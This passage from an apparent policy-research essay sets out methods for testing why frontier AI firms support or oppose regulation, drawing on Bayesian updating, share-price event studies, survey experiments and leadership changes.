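When *r* is 0.3, the 70 observations carry about as much information as 19 independent ones, and the 560 about as much as 23. The extra coding is therefore worthwhile mainly because it lets researchers compare provisions within a firm.

Researchers have plenty of legislation to code. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) describes a collection of 1,260 AI policy instruments and a search that found 558 AI-related bills in Congress since 2015, 14 of which became law. Firms comment publicly on only a few such bills, and only on some of their provisions, so a researcher should record silence as missing data rather than as neutrality.

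### Measuring interest and belief separately from the stance

People with no connection to the firms should score each provision before the firms comment on it, because the panel would be useless if researchers inferred a firm's interest from its stance. The scorers would need to know each firm's revenue, current safety practices and release policy, and would estimate how much the provision would cost that firm relative to its rivals. Kennard's climate study also measured interest independently of stance, because the location of coal does not depend on a company's politics.

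Scoring exposure from an actor's role alone would hide the differences between firms that matter here. *Simulating AI Policy* did this in 351 of its records, without consulting a source, and OpenAI and Anthropic would get the same score for almost everything. Shen (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Opportunity, and Regulatory Uncertainty*, measures companies' exposure to AI from transcripts of their calls with financial analysts. A similar measure of exposure to regulation would be more detailed, but managers choose what to say on those calls, and one who opposes a bill has a reason to talk about its costs.

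The best sources on belief are texts that founders wrote before they had an AI company to protect, such as Altman's blog posts of early 2015. Coders should score these texts without knowing who wrote them. Zuckerberg and LeCun left no comparable texts, so the data would lack the sceptics' early beliefs. Early texts also can't show whether a founder later changed his mind, or rule out that his company's later interests now sustain its stance. Private documents released in lawsuits would be better evidence of a change of mind.

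Mission is easier to measure because it is written into legal documents that carry dates. A researcher could score each firm on who appoints its directors, who can sue to enforce its purpose, and whether anyone outside management can stop a model's release. OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 is especially useful because it changed the firm's score while the chief executive stayed the same. The panel should also include forecasts of each bill's chances made while it was pending, since firms ask for different things when they expect to lose.

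### How far each piece of evidence should move us

Bayes' rule can combine evidence about more than two explanations. A researcher multiplies each explanation's current probability by the probability of seeing the new evidence if that explanation were true, then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%.

Suppose, in this invented example, that an observer thinks a firm is equally likely to support regulation because it fears a catastrophe, wants to burden its rivals, or wants a good reputation. The firm first endorses a mild disclosure law, which it would do with probability 0.8 under each explanation. It then publicly supports a testing requirement that would cost it more than it would cost its rivals. The probability of this is 0.6 if it fears a catastrophe, 0.1 if it wants to burden its rivals, and 0.4 if it wants a good reputation. Finally, somebody leaks the draft bill that the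 firm has been showing legislators. The probability that the firm would keep the testing requirement in such a draft is 0.5 if it fears a catastrophe and 0.1 under either of the other explanations.

| | Fears catastrophe | Wants to burden rivals | Wants a good reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **At the start** | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| **After it endorses the mild law** | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| **After it publicly supports the costly requirement** | 55% | 9% | 36% |
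| **If the leaked draft keeps the requirement** | 86% | 3% | 11% |
| **If the leaked draft omits it** | 40% | 12% | 48% |

The endorsement does not help separate the explanations, because a firm would have given it whether it was motivated by fear, a wish to burden rivals, or a desire for a good reputation. Support for the costly requirement nearly rules out the wish to burden rivals, but it only slightly raises the probability that the firm wants a good reputation, since the firm gets publicity either way. The leaked draft separates fear from reputation, but a draft without the requirement does not prove the firm insincere, because a sincere firm might drop the requirement to win votes.

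Researchers can easily count the same evidence several times. If a sincere firm is 1.2 times as likely as an insincere one to make an endorsement, ten independent endorsements would multiply the odds of sincerity by 1.2¹⁰, or about 6. But if the firm decided once to support disclosure laws and then sent ten similar letters, the ten letters together should multiply the odds by only 1.2.

The results also depend on the probabilities the observer chose. Someone who dislikes the firm could put the chance of a self-interested firm supporting the costly requirement at 0.5 instead of 0.1, and would then learn almost nothing from its support. Observers should therefore write down their probabilities before the firm takes a position. They could base their initial estimates on studies of how often companies in other industries support rules that cost them more than they cost their competitors.

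### Share prices around regulatory news

Investors' reactions to news about a bill provide a measure of a firm's interest that does not come from the firm. An event study compares the firm's return on the day with what the movement of the whole market would have predicted. The difference is the abnormal return:

abnormal return = firm's return − (*α* + *β* × market's return)

The researcher estimates *α* and *β* from earlier trading. *The Price of Permission* (2026), which studies shares that become eligible for certain stock indices, uses the period from 250 to 30 trading days before the event. If *α* is zero and *β* is 1.2, the firm's shares should rise 1.2% on a day when the market rises 1%. If they fall 0.5% instead, the abnormal return is −1.7%. The cumulative abnormal return is the sum of the abnormal returns over the days around the event.

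*Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* (2026), published by the International Monetary Fund, applied this method to the European Union's AI Act. It looked at share prices around April 2021, when the European Commission proposed the Act. Companies that combined a deeper presence in the EU with faster hiring in AI had higher returns. The study's explanation is that investors expected these companies' experience with European regulators to help them cope with the new rules. This fits the idea that regulation can favour the companies best prepared for it. But the finding does not show whether those companies supported the Act, and differences in lobbying did not explain the higher returns.

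Other studies have examined AI news that is not about a particular law. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) compares how shares with high and low sensitivity to AI responded to model releases from five frontier developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI. The same comparison would work for votes on a bill. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) suggests that companies that invest heavily may be especially sensitive to news about AI policy, perhaps because clearer policy reduces uncertainty. If so, a firm's shares could rise on news of a law only because investors like knowing the rules, and a researcher could mistake the rise for evidence that the law gives the firm an advantage over rivals.

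*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) shows how hard it is to find companies that an AI event does not affect. It studied listed companies around news about Anthropic on 24 February 2026. Trading rose sharply among the software-service companies whose business the news threatened, but almost as much in the comparison group.

Researchers have had a share price for Anthropic only since November 2026. A standard event study needs about a year of trading before the event, so the first regulatory event they could study this way would come in late 2027. Alphabet and Meta have long trading histories, but both earn most of their money from advertising, so a law on frontier models would move their shares less.

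Ordinary price movements are a bigger obstacle. Suppose a law would cost a $1 trillion firm $20 billion, and a committee vote raises its chance of passing from 20% to 50%. The firm's value should fall by 0.3 × $20 billion, or $6 billion (0.6%). If the firm's abnormal return typically varies by 2% a day, it varies by about 3.5% over three days, which would hide the fall. A researcher would need to average about 130 such events to detect an effect of that size. A single vote would have a detectable effect at the usual 5% significance level only if the law would cost the firm nearly a quarter of its value.

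Event studies are most likely to be useful for laws that could stop a company from selling its main product. If Anthropic kept supporting such a law after its shares had clearly fallen on news of the law's progress, competitive interest would be a poor explanation for its support. We would learn less if the shares rose, because a sincere firm can also support a law that benefits its shareholders.

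### Experiments on founders and policy staff

A survey experiment could vary the rule while holding other conditions fixed, which real events rarely do. The most suitable kind is a conjoint experiment, in which each person chooses between pairs of hypothetical bills with randomly assigned features. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports one conducted with the public in seven countries. In the same survey, people who thought AI was high-risk were more supportive of regulating it, while political ideology and trust in government made no clear difference. Founders may differ from the public because the rules would affect their companies.

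Researchers could ask founders and policy staff to choose between hypothetical bills that vary in whom they cover, how much risk they remove, who enforces them and whether the company's support would become public. Someone who cares mainly about competition should respond most to whether a bill binds their rivals, while someone who fears catastrophe should respond most to how much risk it removes. Someone who distrusts government in general should prefer a private enforcer even when the bill covers only competitors. If people choose differently when support is public, reputation affects their choices.

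The experiment could also borrow Broockman and colleagues' comparison of Uber and florists. Half the respondents would consider compulsory safety tests for AI models, and the other half compulsory tests for companies that sell synthetic DNA, which could also contribute to a catastrophe. If founders accepted the DNA tests but rejected similar ones for AI, self-interest would be a more likely reason than ideology.

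AI researchers do answer questions of this kind. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked them to imagine that they worked at a company and had come to believe its best model had subjective experience. Support for the project was 54% in the control group and 22% in the group told that the project had no safeguards. Each group had nearly 180 researchers, enough to detect a difference of about 15 percentage points most of the time.

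Frontier firms have too few leaders for this experiment, so it would have to rely on staff or on founders of smaller companies. Broockman and colleagues surveyed nearly 700 technology founders, but most faced no law that threatened their business. An AI lobbyist might answer strategically if she thought legislators would see the results. Answers would also show what individuals want, which may differ from what their company asks for. It would help to survey policy staff in particular, because they write the company's letters, and to compare their anonymous choices with the company's stance.

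### When leaders leave or firms split

If a founder's beliefs determine a company's stance, the stance should change when somebody with different beliefs takes over. A researcher would compare that change with changes at similar firms over the same period. Suppose a company's average score for supporting regulation falls from 1 to −1 after a worried founder leaves, while the other firms' average falls from 0 to −1 because of an election. The departure then accounts for 1 point of the company's 2-point fall, since the other firms also fell by 1.

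Conway and colleagues' results suggest that such changes can matter. The same company tended to take more liberal stances when a larger share of its leaders were Democrats, and more stances on gender when a larger share were women. Only 6% of the stances in their data came from the chief executive personally, so researchers should also record changes among directors and other executives.

A board may replace a chief executive because it already wants a new stance on regulation, so departures through illness or planned retirement are better evidence of a leader's own influence. Researchers should also repeat the check that undermined earlier work on managers' personal styles, by randomly reassigning leaders to companies in the data and testing whether they explain the stances as well as the actual leaders do.

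Few departures from AI firms have provided a good test of whether leaders' beliefs shape a firm's position on regulation. LeCun's departure from Meta in 2025 removed a prominent sceptic, and Meta's stance stayed much the same, but Zuckerberg still controlled the company. Altman returned to OpenAI less than a week after its board dismissed him, too soon for any policy to change.

Anthropic's split from OpenAI looks like a promising case because the two companies began with people who had worked together on the same models. But legislators were not yet debating laws like SB 1047 at the time, so there are no earlier stances to compare. Anthropic's founders also chose to leave, and they needed to distinguish their new company from OpenAI. Internal documents from before the split could show whether the two groups already disagreed about regulation. If another AI company splits, a researcher who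 had already coded its stances could see whether and how each half's stances changed.

### What each explanation predicts

The events in the table could all happen within a few years. We can predict how competitive interest would affect a new market leader's position only if we specify the rule, so the table's prediction is for a rule with high fixed costs, such as compulsory audits, that the leader can afford more easily than its challengers. The predictions for mission apply only to firms that have one. A founder's departure is the event most likely to show whether mission or belief explains a firm's position, because the two explanations predict much the same conduct after the other events.

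| | Anthropic's shares fall clearly as a bill it supports advances | A federal bill with strong blocking powers nears a vote | Another firm becomes the market leader | A founder who fears catastrophe leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Competitive interest** | It weakens or withdraws its support | Firms support the bill if it would hurt their rivals much more than themselves | The new leader becomes keener on costly rules and the old one less keen | No change |
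| **Risk belief** | It keeps its support | Firms with worried leaders support the bill, even if it could block their own models first | No change | Support fades if the successor is less worried |
| **Ideology** | No change | Leaders who distrust government oppose the bill, even if it would hurt their rivals more | No change | The stance moves towards the successor's general view of regulation |
| **Mission** | It keeps its support | Anthropic and OpenAI are more favourable than firms with similar interests and no mission | No change | No change while the same body chooses the board |
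| **Reputation and recruitment** | It keeps its support if staff and customers still value it | Firms with worried staff or cautious customers support the bill publicly but ask for weaker terms in private | No change unless the firm's staff or customers change | No change unless staff or customers want something different |
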